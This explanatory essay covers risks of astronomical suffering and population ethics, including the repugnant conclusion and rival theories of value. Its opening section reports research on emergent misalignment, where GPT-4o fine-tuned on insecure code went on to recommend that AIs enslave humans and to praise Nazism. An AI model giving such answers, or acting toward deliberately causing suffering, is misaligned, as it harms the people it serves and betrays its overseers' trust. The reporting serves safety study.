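Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found a similar spread in language models. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer contained code with a security flaw and no comment or warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

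They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers recommended that AIs enslave humans, some praised Nazi ideology, and others gave dangerous advice. The rate was about 50% for the more recent GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

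Models did not show this effect when they were trained on secure code, when they were trained to comply with harmful requests, or when they were trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intention the training examples seem to express. An assistant that secretly gives people unsafe code looks malicious, and a model trained on such examples may learn to be malicious as well as to write unsafe code.

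In another experiment, researchers trained models only on number sequences. A model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" had generated the sequences, so they often included numbers such as 666, but the researchers removed the instructions before training. The trained models also gave malicious answers, especially when the format of the question resembled the training data.

These results make one part of the agential story more credible by showing that a developer can accidentally give a model broadly harmful tendencies, without training it on any examples of the harmful behaviour that later appears. The tendencies seem to be linked, so strengthening one can bring out others. Later work found that at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, so a few bad examples in a large dataset would be unlikely to produce it. That work also found that a little further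 training on harmless examples greatly reduced the effect.

But to cause an s-risk deliberately, an AI would have to pursue suffering consistently, over a long time, and with great power. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Even the affected GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time. The main test had eight questions, and another language model judged the answers. Betley and colleagues caution that such tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The experiments do not estimate the probability of an s-risk or show that any model had the goal of increasing suffering.

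### Suffering in nature

Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predation without anyone intending it. If similar animals live or will evolve on many other planets, their suffering could be astronomical. Baumann finds this less worrying than the other two classes, because we have seen no alien life and have little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering. DiGiovanni replies that the absence of visible civilisations doesn't rule out sentient animals, since the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life.

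This would be a preventable s-risk only if our descendants could reach those planets and then failed to help. They might not care about the animals, might have other priorities, or might want to leave nature undisturbed. They might also fear making things worse, as people today reasonably fear that large interventions in ecosystems would. Better forecasting with AI would weaken that last reason but not the others.

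People or AIs might instead carry wildlife to planets that have none. Baumann counts this as an incidental s-risk, because an agent would be responsible for it. They would want living worlds, perhaps because they value wild nature for its own sake, and would accept or ignore the animals' suffering. DiGiovanni thinks the incentives for this may be fairly weak, but people who love nature would not regard digital minds as a substitute. This scenario doesn't depend on whether digital minds can be conscious.

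### Why these futures may be improbable

Suffering on this scale has never happened, so there is no direct evidence of how often it would. Most agents have goals other than causing suffering, and they would usually shape the future to achieve those goals. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. A superintelligent AI might even prevent such outcomes. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers both how it could cause them and how it could prevent them.

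Each scenario also requires several conditions to hold together. Suppose that digital labour causes an s-risk only if digital minds can suffer, someone creates them in astronomical numbers, painless designs cost more, and nobody with enough power insists on paying for them. If each condition has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the scenario has about a 0.8% chance of happening.

The Center for Reducing Suffering answers that each scenario can be very unlikely while the chance that at least one happens is not negligible. Ten independent scenarios at 0.8% each would give a combined chance of about 8%. But the scenarios are not fully independent. If digital minds cannot suffer, that rules out suffering from digital labour, sentient simulations and threats to create suffering minds, and adding more scenarios that depend on digital suffering would not raise the total.

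The Center also cites factory farming as evidence that people will use new technology in ways that cause enormous suffering. This precedent supports incidental s-risks much better than agential ones, because the suffering results from people's indifference to the animals' welfare. We can learn little from it about whether an AI would ever want its victims to suffer.

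## The repugnant conclusion and its version with terrible lives

Suppose one of these scenarios happens in part of a very large civilisation, so that ten billion people live in torment while a vast number of others have lives barely worth living. On the total view, this future is better than a small civilisation in which everyone flourishes, as long as there are enough of these others. This ranking extends the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

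Parfit's repugnant conclusion starts with a population of ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. However good their lives are, we can imagine a far bigger population that would be better if nothing else differed, although everyone in it would have a life barely worth living. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit pictures such a life as containing only muzak and potatoes. He called the conclusion repugnant because he found it very hard to accept, and he spent much of his career looking for a theory that avoids it.

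### Deriving it from the total view

Ten billion lives at +80 have a total of 8×10^11. At +0.01 each, 8×10^13 lives have the same total, and 10^14 lives have a larger one. In general, M lives at a low positive level e have a greater total than N lives at a high level h whenever M is larger than N × h ÷ e. Some finite number of lives is always large enough, however close e is to zero, because on the total view the last life added counts as much as the first.

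Parfit also found an argument for the repugnant conclusion that does not assume the total view, so rejecting that view may not be enough to avoid the conclusion. The argument compares outcomes two at a time and relies on judgements that many people accept before they have any theory of population.

### Deriving it without the total view

Philosophers call this the mere addition argument because its first step adds people without changing anything for those already there. The numbers below are illustrative.

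| Outcome | Who lives, and how well | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at +80 | 800 billion | +80 |
| A+ | 10 billion at +80 and another 10 billion at +32 | 1,120 billion | +56 |
| B | 20 billion at +64 | 1,280 billion | +64 |

The first premise is that A+ is not worse than A. The original ten billion people are as well off as before, and the added people have lives worth living. The second premise is that B is better than A+. The two populations are the same size, but B has higher total and average welfare, and no inequality. Together, these premises seem to imply that B is better than A.

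We can keep repeating the procedure. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone at 80% of the previous level. After 41 rounds there are about 2.2×10^22 people, each below +0.01, and every round was apparently an improvement.

This version has a gap. Parfit thought that A+ might be neither better nor worse than A, without being exactly as good. B could then be better than A+ but not better than A. Choices between careers can work the same way. A small pay rise makes a job in law better than it was, but need not make it better than a career in music if the two were already hard to compare.

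Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, closes the gap by making the original people slightly better off when the extra people are added. In the first outcome, one million people are at +100. In the second, the same million are at +101, and another 99 million people are at +1. In the third, all 100 million are at +3. Total welfare is 100 million, 200 million and 300 million respectively.

Huemer needs three premises to conclude that the last outcome is better than the first. The first is that an outcome improves if everyone already in it gains and anyone added has a worthwhile life. The second is that, for a fixed group of people, a higher total, a higher average and greater equality together make an outcome better. The third is transitivity, which means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

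Opponents most often reject the premise about newcomers. Huemer defends it by pointing out that everyone who would exist in either outcome has a self-interested reason to prefer the second, since the original people gain a unit and the newcomers get a life worth living. Even philosophers who think the interests of people who might never exist should not count can accept this step, because the original million are better off. Anyone who rejects it must hold that adding worthwhile lives can make the world worse by enough to cancel a benefit to everyone else, as some rival theories of value imply.

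Rejecting the premise about equality means believing that equality itself can make things worse, which hardly anyone does. Someone who gives up transitivity can lose money through trades they prefer at every step. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they would pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They would then have A again but would have paid three fees.

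Rejecting the total view therefore isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. A critic also has to reject at least one of Huemer's three premises. This doesn't show that the premises are all true, since someone could be more confident that the conclusion is false than that all three premises are true.

### Adding terrible lives

In the simplest version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, nobody in the larger population has a bad life. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) states a harsher version, the very repugnant conclusion. On this version, any population in which everyone has the same very high wellbeing is worse, other things being equal, than a population made up of any given number of lives with very negative wellbeing and enough lives barely worth living.

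It is important that we fix how many people suffer and how badly before we choose the number of barely good lives. Suppose we compare ten billion excellent lives at +80 with a population of ten billion terrible lives at −80 and 10^15 barely good lives at +0.01. The excellent lives sum to 8×10^11. In the other population, the terrible lives contribute −8×10^11 and the barely good ones 10^13, for a total of 9.2×10^12. The total view ranks this population higher, by a factor of more than ten. If there were a trillion terrible lives instead of ten billion, about 8.1×10^15 barely good lives would be enough for the total view to still rank it higher.

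This version matters for s-risks because it implies that a future with a vast population in torment can be better than an excellent one. Suppose 10^14 people live at +80 over the whole of a peaceful human future on Earth. In another future, digital minds fill the Solar System, with 10^25 at −80 and 10^30 at +0.01. The suffering is astronomical by almost any standard, but the total view ranks this future above the peaceful one because its total welfare is about a trillion times larger.

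On the total view, the digital civilisation would be even better without its tormented minds, so preventing the torment while leaving everyone else's lives unchanged would be an enormous improvement. But if the only way to prevent the torment were to prevent the civilisation, doing so would, on that view, make the outcome worse. Someone who thinks that 10^25 tormented minds make the digital future worse than the peaceful one, however many mildly happy minds also exist, has to reject the total view.

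Even Parfit's original version can involve enormous suffering, depending on what the lives are like. A life with 1,000 units of happiness and 999.99 units of suffering adds up to +0.01, and so does a life of uniform mild contentment. Parfit called a world of the turbulent lives Roller-Coaster Z, and set it aside in favour of a drab world of mildly contented ones.

### Accepting one conclusion and rejecting the other

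Arrhenius suggests that we could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject the version with terrible lives, because we give more weight to suffering than to happiness. But any fixed, finite weight only raises the number of barely good lives needed to outweigh the terrible ones. If each unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of happiness, the ten billion terrible lives contribute −8×10^14, and a little over 8×10^16 barely good lives still outweigh them.

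The mere addition argument does not by itself lead to the very repugnant conclusion, because it never adds anyone with a bad life. Two further claims are enough to reach that conclusion. One is that enough excellent lives can compensate for ten billion terrible ones. The other is separability, which Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines as the principle that the ranking of two populations does not depend on the situation of other people whom the choice does not affect.

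Suppose that a trillion excellent lives together with ten billion terrible ones would be better than ten billion excellent lives alone. According to the repugnant conclusion, some vast population of barely good lives is better than the trillion excellent ones. By separability, it is still better when the ten billion terrible lives are added to both populations. By transitivity, the barely good lives and the terrible ones are together better than the ten billion excellent lives alone.

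So anyone who accepts Parfit's conclusion, separability and transitivity must also accept the harsher version, unless they deny that excellent lives can compensate for torment. Many people would be reluctant to deny that. For example, the reader who objected to the older definition of an s-risk thought that a future with ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one would be wonderful.

An argument from Huemer supports compensation in milder cases. It seems good, or at least not bad, to create a million happy people along with one slightly unhappy one. If it were bad, it would also be bad for humanity to continue, since more than one person in a million in each generation is unhappy. And if doing this once is not bad, doing it many times should not be bad either. But in Huemer's example, the unhappy person has a welfare of −10 and the others +10. Someone could accept this argument and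 still think that a life of constant agony is different, because the argument doesn't show that what is true of slight unhappiness is also true of torment.

That position also has consequences for extinction. Mogensen considers the view that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it. If even one such life is virtually certain to occur in the future, it would apparently be better if nobody else ever lived. Mogensen notes that one could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that it is uncertain whether anyone will ever experience it. But s-risk scenarios include deliberate torture with advanced technology, so someone might reach even a very extreme threshold.

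Accepting the repugnant conclusion still leaves conflicts between plausible principles. Earlier impossibility results in population ethics all required avoiding the repugnant conclusion, so one could escape them by accepting it. Arrhenius replaces that requirement with a weaker condition, only slightly stronger than avoiding the very repugnant conclusion, and proves that no axiology satisfies both it and four other plausible conditions.

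### What the experts agreed on

In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 authors, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Greaves, MacAskill and several long-standing defenders of the repugnant conclusion. They agree that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the conclusion, and that its other properties may turn out to be decisive. They also agree that the conclusion gives us no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, even though it follows from many plausible principles. They think the field has focused too much on avoiding the conclusion.

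The 29 authors take no position on whether the repugnant conclusion or the total view is right, or on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. They also disagree about the reasons for their shared position. Some distrust the intuition against the conclusion, for example, while others doubt that "a life worth living" is defined well enough for the conclusion to have a clear meaning.

Zuber and colleagues also quote a 2017 paper in which Parfit called some of his earlier reasoning a mistake, on the grounds that we can't reject strong arguments just by saying their conclusions are implausible. They add that Parfit might never have agreed with their three claims.

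None of those claims is about terrible lives, so a signatory could consistently require any adequate theory to avoid the very repugnant conclusion. Whether that requirement would be reasonable depends on how well the arguments for tolerating Parfit's conclusion work when some of the lives are terrible.

### Distrust of large numbers

Parfit thought his example was a fair test of the total view because we can imagine it. He contrasted it with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being whose life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's, which nobody can picture. Parfit argued that we can picture a life of muzak and potatoes, and also many such lives.

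Huemer doubts that we can picture enough people. We feel much the same about a million years of some pleasure as about a billion. We are also bad at seeing how small quantities add up. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. If our intuitions depend strongly on how well people live and hardly at all on how many there are, we would favour the smaller, better-off population whether or not numbers matter.

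This is a good reason to put less trust in the intuition against Parfit's conclusion, but a weaker reason to distrust the intuition against the version with terrible lives. If we divide every population in the worked example by ten billion, we are comparing one excellent life with one life of torment and 100,000 lives barely worth living. A hundred thousand people would fill a large stadium, so we can picture the numbers involved. The total view still ranks the outcome with the tormented person higher, by 920 to 80, and many people would find that hard to believe. Our trouble with large numbers may also make us underestimate the torment in the original comparison, since we can't fully imagine ten billion people in torment any better than 10^15 people who are slightly happy.

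The difficulty with small quantities does carry over, because 100,000 tiny benefits may add up to more than we think. Huemer mentions speed limits, which few people want to lower much even though doing so would save lives. We therefore seem to accept some deaths for the convenience of many. The comparison is imperfect because most people who risk a crash also enjoy the convenience, while the people with terrible lives in Arrhenius's example get nothing from the barely good lives of the others.

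A related worry is that we judge the two worlds by asking which one we would rather live in, which ignores everyone who exists only in the larger population. Tännsjö (2002), in *Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, recommends comparing a small chance of an excellent life, and otherwise no life at all, with the certainty of a life barely worth living. In the example with terrible lives, the first option would be a 1 in 100,000 chance of an excellent life, and otherwise no life. The second would be a life barely worth living, but with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a life of torment instead. The second option has the higher expected wellbeing, but it would not be strange to refuse it, even though this comparison corrects for the bias.

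### What a barely good life is like

The repugnant conclusion sounds worse if we picture the larger population as miserable. Huemer observes that we can rarely determine a life's exact level of welfare even from a detailed description, so we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at +2. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, suggests that ordinary lives in prosperous countries, with their ups and downs, may come to about +1. If so, the larger population might consist of people much like the reader.

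Tännsjö also changes the smaller population to ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and each accumulate +1,000 over eighty years. It is much less obvious that this world is better than one with far more ordinary people at +1. Tännsjö concludes that we resist the repugnant conclusion because of details in the example, such as the loss of great music, and not because it trades quality for numbers.

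Huemer says some people find the claim about ordinary lives much more plausible than others do. The claim makes the ranking depend heavily on exactly where the neutral level lies.

Describing the barely good lives more favorably doesn't change the terrible lives in the very repugnant conclusion, so Tännsjö redescribes those too. In his version, they resemble ordinary lives but accumulate −1 in welfare every eighty years, and they are very negative only because they last for many centuries. Tännsjö thinks adding these lives makes the conclusion no more repugnant than Parfit's.

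Tännsjö grants that the conclusion may seem repugnant if the victims suffer terribly at each moment. He treats this as a separate concern about intense suffering, which a total view can accommodate by giving such suffering extra weight. That concern is the one that matters in s-risk scenarios, because their victims do suffer intensely. But since Tännsjö wants the extra weight to be a matter of degree, enough barely good lives would still outweigh any amount of torment.

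Tännsjö thinks we should rely on the intuition against the abstract conclusion only if it holds in every concrete version. Yet he accepts that a single counterexample would make the repugnant conclusion false, since it covers every excellent population. The same is true of Arrhenius's conclusion, which covers any number of very negative lives. It is false if even one population in torment is so bad that no number of barely good lives could outweigh it.

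### Whether anyone will face the choice

Huemer also denies that the total view recommends a crowded, drab world in practice. As a population grows, crowding and scarcity eventually lower everyone's wellbeing, so total wellbeing probably peaks well before lives become barely worth living. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, argue that population ethics makes little difference to climate policy. Even if birth and death rates immediately moved to levels that stabilize the population in the long run, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower.

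These arguments work best for planners who want to increase wellbeing, and for decisions about the next few decades. Choosing between an Earthbound future and a civilisation spread across the Solar System could change the number of lives by a factor of 10^16. Whoever creates those lives may not be trying to maximise wellbeing. A civilisation built on cheap digital labour might leave most of its workers barely content and a minority in torment. The total view could rank that future above a small, excellent one, even though nobody guided by that view would have chosen to build it that way.

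## Theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion and what they cost

Anyone who won't rank a vast, drab civilisation with a tormented minority above a small, excellent one needs a formula other than the sum of wellbeing. Two futures from the previous section can test the alternatives: the peaceful one, with 10^14 people at +80, and the digital one, with 10^25 minds at −80 and 10^30 at +0.01. The total view ranks the digital future higher. The theories below all avoid this, but they have different drawbacks, and some have odd implications for torment.

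### The average view

Under the average view, the peaceful future scores +80 and the digital one about +0.009. This view avoids the repugnant conclusion because lives at +0.01 can't raise an average above +0.01, however many there are.

For the same reason, the number of victims doesn't matter on the average view. Ten billion lives at −80 have the same average as twenty billion at −80, so doubling a population in torment makes the outcome no worse. Adding ten billion lives at −79 to the original ten billion raises the average to −79.5, which counts as an improvement. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes a case Parfit named Hell Three. Sadistic tyrants truthfully tell the people they torment that any children they have will be made to suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that these people ought to have children.

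These examples assume that nobody else ever lives. The average should cover everyone in history, including animals if they have wellbeing, and Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show how much difference this makes in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Suppose that Z lives exist whatever we do, with an average wellbeing of c. Adding n lives with an average of Q changes the overall average by n(Q − c) ÷ (Z + n). If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for all our options, so their ranking depends on n(Q − c), and the number of lives added matters again.

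Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6×10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Most had short lives, so their average wellbeing was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. When we left past lives out of the foundation's choice at the start, the average view slightly favoured the extra point of survival. If we include these mammals and assume their average wellbeing was zero, preventing the terrible future becomes about twenty times as valuable as the extra point of survival, as it is on the total view.

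But 10^25 tormented minds would outnumber the mammals by more than ten million to one. The average for all of history would then be almost exactly −80, and 10^30 victims would hardly lower it further. On the average view, then, how much the size of an s-risk matters depends on how many aliens there are. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are common, nearly all of them are beyond our influence. With 10^40 alien lives at an average of zero, 10^30 victims would be about 100,000 times as bad as 10^25.

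One could avoid this by averaging only over lives that our actions might affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that it is hard to see why we should improve the average in our own part of the universe if that makes the whole universe worse.

### Critical levels and critical ranges

On the critical-level view, which the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, the value of a population is the sum of (u − c), where u is each person's wellbeing and c is a fixed critical level. If c is +1, a life at +0.01 counts as −0.99, so adding more such lives makes things worse and the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow.

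The digital future now ranks far below the peaceful one, mostly because of its mildly happy minds, which contribute −9.9×10^29, compared with −8.1×10^26 from the tormented minds. Preventing the happy minds would be worth about 1,200 times as much as preventing the tormented ones.

Suppose we must add one of two groups to a population without affecting anyone already in it. Under a critical-level view with the level set at 1, a thousand lives at −80 count as −81,000 and a million lives at +0.5 count as −500,000, so adding the thousand lives of torment is better. Arrhenius calls the implication that adding some terrible lives can be better than adding a larger number of lives worth living the sadistic conclusion. *Population Ethics* calls the name misleading because the view treats some lives worth living as bad rather than treating torment as good.

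The average view has the same implication. If a million people are at +80, adding a thousand at −80 lowers the average to about 79.8, while adding a million at +60 lowers it to 70.

With a positive critical level, a world where every life is torment can rank above a world where every life is worth living. Arrhenius calls this the strong sadistic conclusion. If the critical level is 1, ten billion lives at −80 count as −8.1×10^11, while a trillion lives at +0.01 count as −9.9×10^11, which is worse.

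A critical level also doesn't prevent modestly good lives from outweighing torment, as long as those lives are above the level. If the level is +1, a population with a little over 1.6×10^14 lives at +1.01 and ten billion at −80 ranks above one with ten billion lives at +80. Whether this is any easier to accept than the very repugnant conclusion depends on how good a life at +1.01 is.

The critical-range view replaces the single critical level with a range, say from 0 to +1. Adding a life with welfare above the range makes an outcome better, and adding one below it makes the outcome worse. Adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse than before, but not exactly as good either. On one version of the view, an outcome is better than another only if it is better for every critical level in the range.

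A thousand lives at −80 and a million at +0.5 are then incomparable additions, because the million count as anything from −500,000 to +500,000. This avoids both the sadistic and the repugnant conclusions. But the digital future is also incomparable with the peaceful one, since it ranks higher if the level is 0 and lower if the level is +1. It is even incomparable with an empty universe. The theory therefore doesn't support the conviction that the peaceful future is better, and it gives no guidance on whether to prevent the digital one.

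### When extra lives count for less and less

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. In the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1), where n is the number of people and k is between 0 and 1. Each additional person adds less to the multiplier than the one before, and the multiplier never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − k). The view therefore ranks small populations roughly by total wellbeing and very large ones roughly by average wellbeing.

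Arrhenius shows that Ng's formula also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose k is 0.9 and the population is one person at +100. Adding two people at +1 gives an average of 34 and a multiplier of 2.71, for a value of about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives an average of 49.5 and a multiplier of 1.9, for a higher value of about 94.

With a k much closer to 1, the limit could be ten billion. A future with 10^25 lives at −80 would then be less than a hundredth of one percent worse than one with 10^11. Such a small difference undermines the case for focusing on the worst possible futures. On the total view, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^25 such lives is worse than the certainty of 10^11, but on Ng's view it is only about a billionth as bad.

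A natural repair to Ng's view is to discount extra good lives but count every bad life in full. This limits the total value of good lives but not the total disvalue of bad ones. With the same limit of ten billion, happy lives at +80 can never contribute more than 8×10^11, so slightly more than ten billion lives at −80 outweigh any number of them. Althaus and Gloor's future, with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, would be excellent on Ng's view but catastrophic on the repaired one.

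The repair leads to what Parfit called the absurd conclusion. Suppose a world has a billion people at +80 and one at −80, and the number of people in each group is repeatedly multiplied by ten. The proportion of miserable people never changes, but after ten rounds the good and bad lives cancel out, and after eleven the world is worse than nothing. *Population Ethics* says that a defender must allow extra good lives to sometimes compensate for extra bad ones without creating new problems, which it calls no easy task.

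Other versions discount people according to their rank. Theodore Sider described one, without endorsing it, that ranks happy people from the happiest down and unhappy people from the most miserable up. The first person in each ranking gets full weight, and each later person gets less. Suppose each person gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If a hundred people are at −80, another life at −80 subtracts only about 0.002, while a first happy life at +0.01 adds the full 0.01. Adding both lives therefore counts as improving a world of torment. This version avoids the sadistic conclusion but favours inequality. Two people at +18.5 and +1 have a total value of 19.4, while two people at +10 have only 19.

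Rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before. Althaus and Gloor's future contains 10^25 tormented minds and 10^35 happy inhabitants. If the weights fall slowly enough to add up to about ten billion, the tormented minds receive practically all of the weight, and the future ranks about as low as it would without the happy inhabitants. Tarsney and Thomas find a further oddity, which they call the Snobbish Conclusion. In some circumstances, adding one excellent life does so much harm that no number of even better lives can make up for it, because enough slightly better lives already exist.

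How fast the value of extra lives declines also matters. *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson, 2021) starts from the judgement that adding someone with a very good life by today's standards does not make the world worse. Suppose that ten trillion people will ever live and that the average life will be a hundred times as good as that person's. Adding that person lowers the average, so in an average-based formula like Ng's, the multiplier for population size must still be rising fast enough at ten trillion to make up for the drop. By the paper's reasoning, ten trillion lives at +1 would then be better than ten billion at +90. A defender of such a formula can avoid this conclusion only by accepting that adding one very good life would make the world of ten trillion worse.

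### An impossibility theorem

*Revisiting variable-value population principles* cites a proof by Blackorby and colleagues that helps explain this pattern. Under a mild technical condition, any theory that ranks populations of the same size by their total wellbeing must imply at least one of the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The proof doesn't cover Sider's version, which ranks equal-sized populations differently. Arrhenius proves a broader result, that no theory can meet all six of these conditions.

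| Condition | What it requires | Who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better | No theory known to Arrhenius |
| Addition | If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone else, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off | No theory known to Arrhenius |
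| Limited priority for bad lives | For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding n + 1 barely good lives | A view that looks only at the worst-off person |
| No repugnant conclusion | Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of barely good ones | Total view |
| No sadistic conclusion | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones | Average view, critical-level view, Ng's view |
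| No preference for inequality | An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average | Sider's version |

To see why the conditions conflict, suppose there are four levels of wellbeing, all barely positive, with level 4 the highest. Suppose also that A is a population of excellent lives, and that no population of barely good lives is better than A. If a huge crowd at level 3 is added to A, the average falls below level 4. A population of the same size as this mixture, with everyone at level 4, is at least as good as the mixture, and A is at least as good as that population. So adding the crowd does not improve A. By the addition condition, adding a small group at level 4 must be at least as good as adding the crowd. If adding the group were worse than adding the crowd, it would make A worse, and then adding the larger and worse-off crowd would have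 to be at least as bad.

The rest of the proof leads back to its starting point:

1. A with the small group at level 4 is at least as good as A with the crowd at level 3.
2. A with the crowd is better than an equal population of the same size at level 2, by dominance.
3. That equal population is at least as good as A with some extra excellent lives and a huge crowd at level 1, because it is equal and has a higher average.
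4. This is at least as good as A with the same extra excellent lives and one slightly bad life, because the sadistic conclusion is false.
5. This last population is at least as good as A with the small group at level 4, by the limited-priority condition.

A with the small group would therefore be better than itself, which is impossible.

The theorem doesn't show which condition to give up. It also assumes that only wellbeing matters to the ranking, that the ranking is transitive, and that any two populations are comparable. The critical-range view avoids the theorem by denying that all populations are comparable. Arrhenius doubts that this is satisfactory, because if we can compare people's wellbeing and nothing else matters, it is unclear why a population of excellent lives should be incomparable with one of barely good lives. Accepting the repugnant conclusion also avoids this theorem,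 but not the later one by Arrhenius.

### Whether every theory has repugnant implications

Defenders of the total view have another response. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue that rival views seem to avoid the conclusion only because philosophers compare populations as if nobody else existed. Real choices add people to a world where others have already lived, even if none are still alive.

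In one of their examples, ten people have a welfare of −10, and we can add either ten people at +9 or ten thousand people at a millionth of a unit above zero. The first option raises the average to −0.5 and the second raises it to about −0.01, so the average view favours adding the ten thousand people with barely good lives, while the total view favours adding the ten people at +9.

A larger example includes lives of torment, at −80. Suppose 10^15 people exist at +0.001 and nothing we do affects them. We can add either ten billion people at +80, or ten billion at −80 together with 10^15 at +0.01. The first option brings average welfare to about 0.0018 and the second to about 0.0051. The average view therefore favours the second, even though nobody in the existing population has a bad life.

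Spears and Budolfson prove the same result for a wide class of theories, including the total, average and variable-value views that rank equal-sized populations by their totals. For any number of excellent lives and any number of terrible ones, there is some existing population to which it would be better to add the terrible lives and enough barely good ones than to add the excellent lives. Their main condition is that, as the number of people at one level of wellbeing grows, any fixed group of other people makes less difference to how the whole population ranks against populations of the same size in which everyone is equally well off. They conclude that repugnant implications are no reason to reject the total view in particular.

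A defender of the average view can reply that the existing population matters. In Parfit's original example, we are asked to give up a world where everyone flourishes. In the larger example, both options lead to a world of barely good lives, and the ten billion excellent lives would be only one in every 100,000. Someone can object to losing Parfit's world without objecting to this choice. Spears and Budolfson assume that if a theory's verdict is disqualifying without a background population, it is also disqualifying with one. Anyone who thinks unaffected people should make no difference can easily accept this assumption, but the average view holds that they should make a difference.

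This reply works much better for the original conclusion than for the version with torment. The existence of distant strangers at +0.001 hardly seems to make it acceptable to create ten billion tormented people instead of ten billion flourishing ones. The example also isn't far-fetched if past animals form a large background population with average welfare near zero. Even if every theory has such implications, they may still be objectionable. We could conclude that no theory is satisfactory, as Arrhenius's theorem suggests, rather than that the implications are harmless.

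Spears and Budolfson's main theorem does not cover views with a positive critical level or rank-discounted utilitarianism, so they extend the definition of a repugnant conclusion to include tiny gains for people who already exist. On the critical-level view, creating ten billion lives at welfare −80 instead of ten billion at +80 loses 1.6×10^12 units, and a gain of 0.001 for each of two quadrillion existing people more than makes up for it. A critic may well find this repugnant, but would then be objecting to adding up small benefits at all, even when the number of people is fixed.

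### Where the theories agree about s-risks

The table compares the theories' verdicts on three futures, counting only the people who live in them. The critical level is +1, the range runs from 0 to +1, and both variable-value views have a limit of ten billion.

| Theory | 10^30 victims at −80 instead of 10^25 | 10^25 at −80 and 10^35 at +80 | 10^25 at −80 and 10^30 at +0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 times as bad | Good | Good |
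| Average | No worse | Good | Very slightly good |
| Critical-level | 100,000 times as bad | Good | Bad |
| Critical-range | 100,000 times as bad | Good | Incomparable with an empty universe |
| Variable-value (Ng) | Hardly any worse | Good | Very slightly good |
| Variable-value, bad lives in full | 100,000 times as bad | Bad | Bad |

On all six theories, a future that contains only lives at −80 is bad, and raising its victims' wellbeing without changing their number makes it better. The theories differ on how much worse a larger s-risk is and on whether happy lives elsewhere can make up for it. A project that makes digital workers' lives less painful therefore does good on all six. Preventing the whole digital civilisation in the last column does good on the critical-level view and on the variable-value view that counts bad lives in full, but great harm on the total view.

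## Views that give suffering priority and their own hard cases

Five of the six theories in that table count a future with 10^25 lives at −80 and 10^35 at +80 as good. Many people who work on s-risks disagree because they hold suffering-focused views, which give primary or special importance to preventing suffering. In a general introduction, Knutsson and Vinding describe a varied family of such views with no sharp boundary. Some concern duties, rights or character. Those that rank outcomes differ mainly in how far happiness can make up for suffering.

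### Extra weight for suffering, or no weight for happiness

Weak negative utilitarianism, the mildest of these views, counts both happiness and suffering but gives more weight to a unit of suffering. Knutsson and Vinding defend giving suffering priority by pointing to its urgency. When people speak of an emergency, they mean that someone faces severe harm, not that a contented person could be happier. But as noted earlier, giving suffering a fixed extra weight does not avoid the very repugnant conclusion.

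Strong negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight, so an act is right if no alternative would lead to less total suffering. Philosophers associate the idea with Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the aim of the greatest happiness with the least avoidable suffering. Strong negative utilitarianism avoids the very repugnant conclusion because the barely good lives cannot make up for the terrible ones.

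Vinding (2020) argues in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering* that rival views assume pleasure can cancel out suffering, but that it is unclear in what sense it does so or what justifies the assumption.

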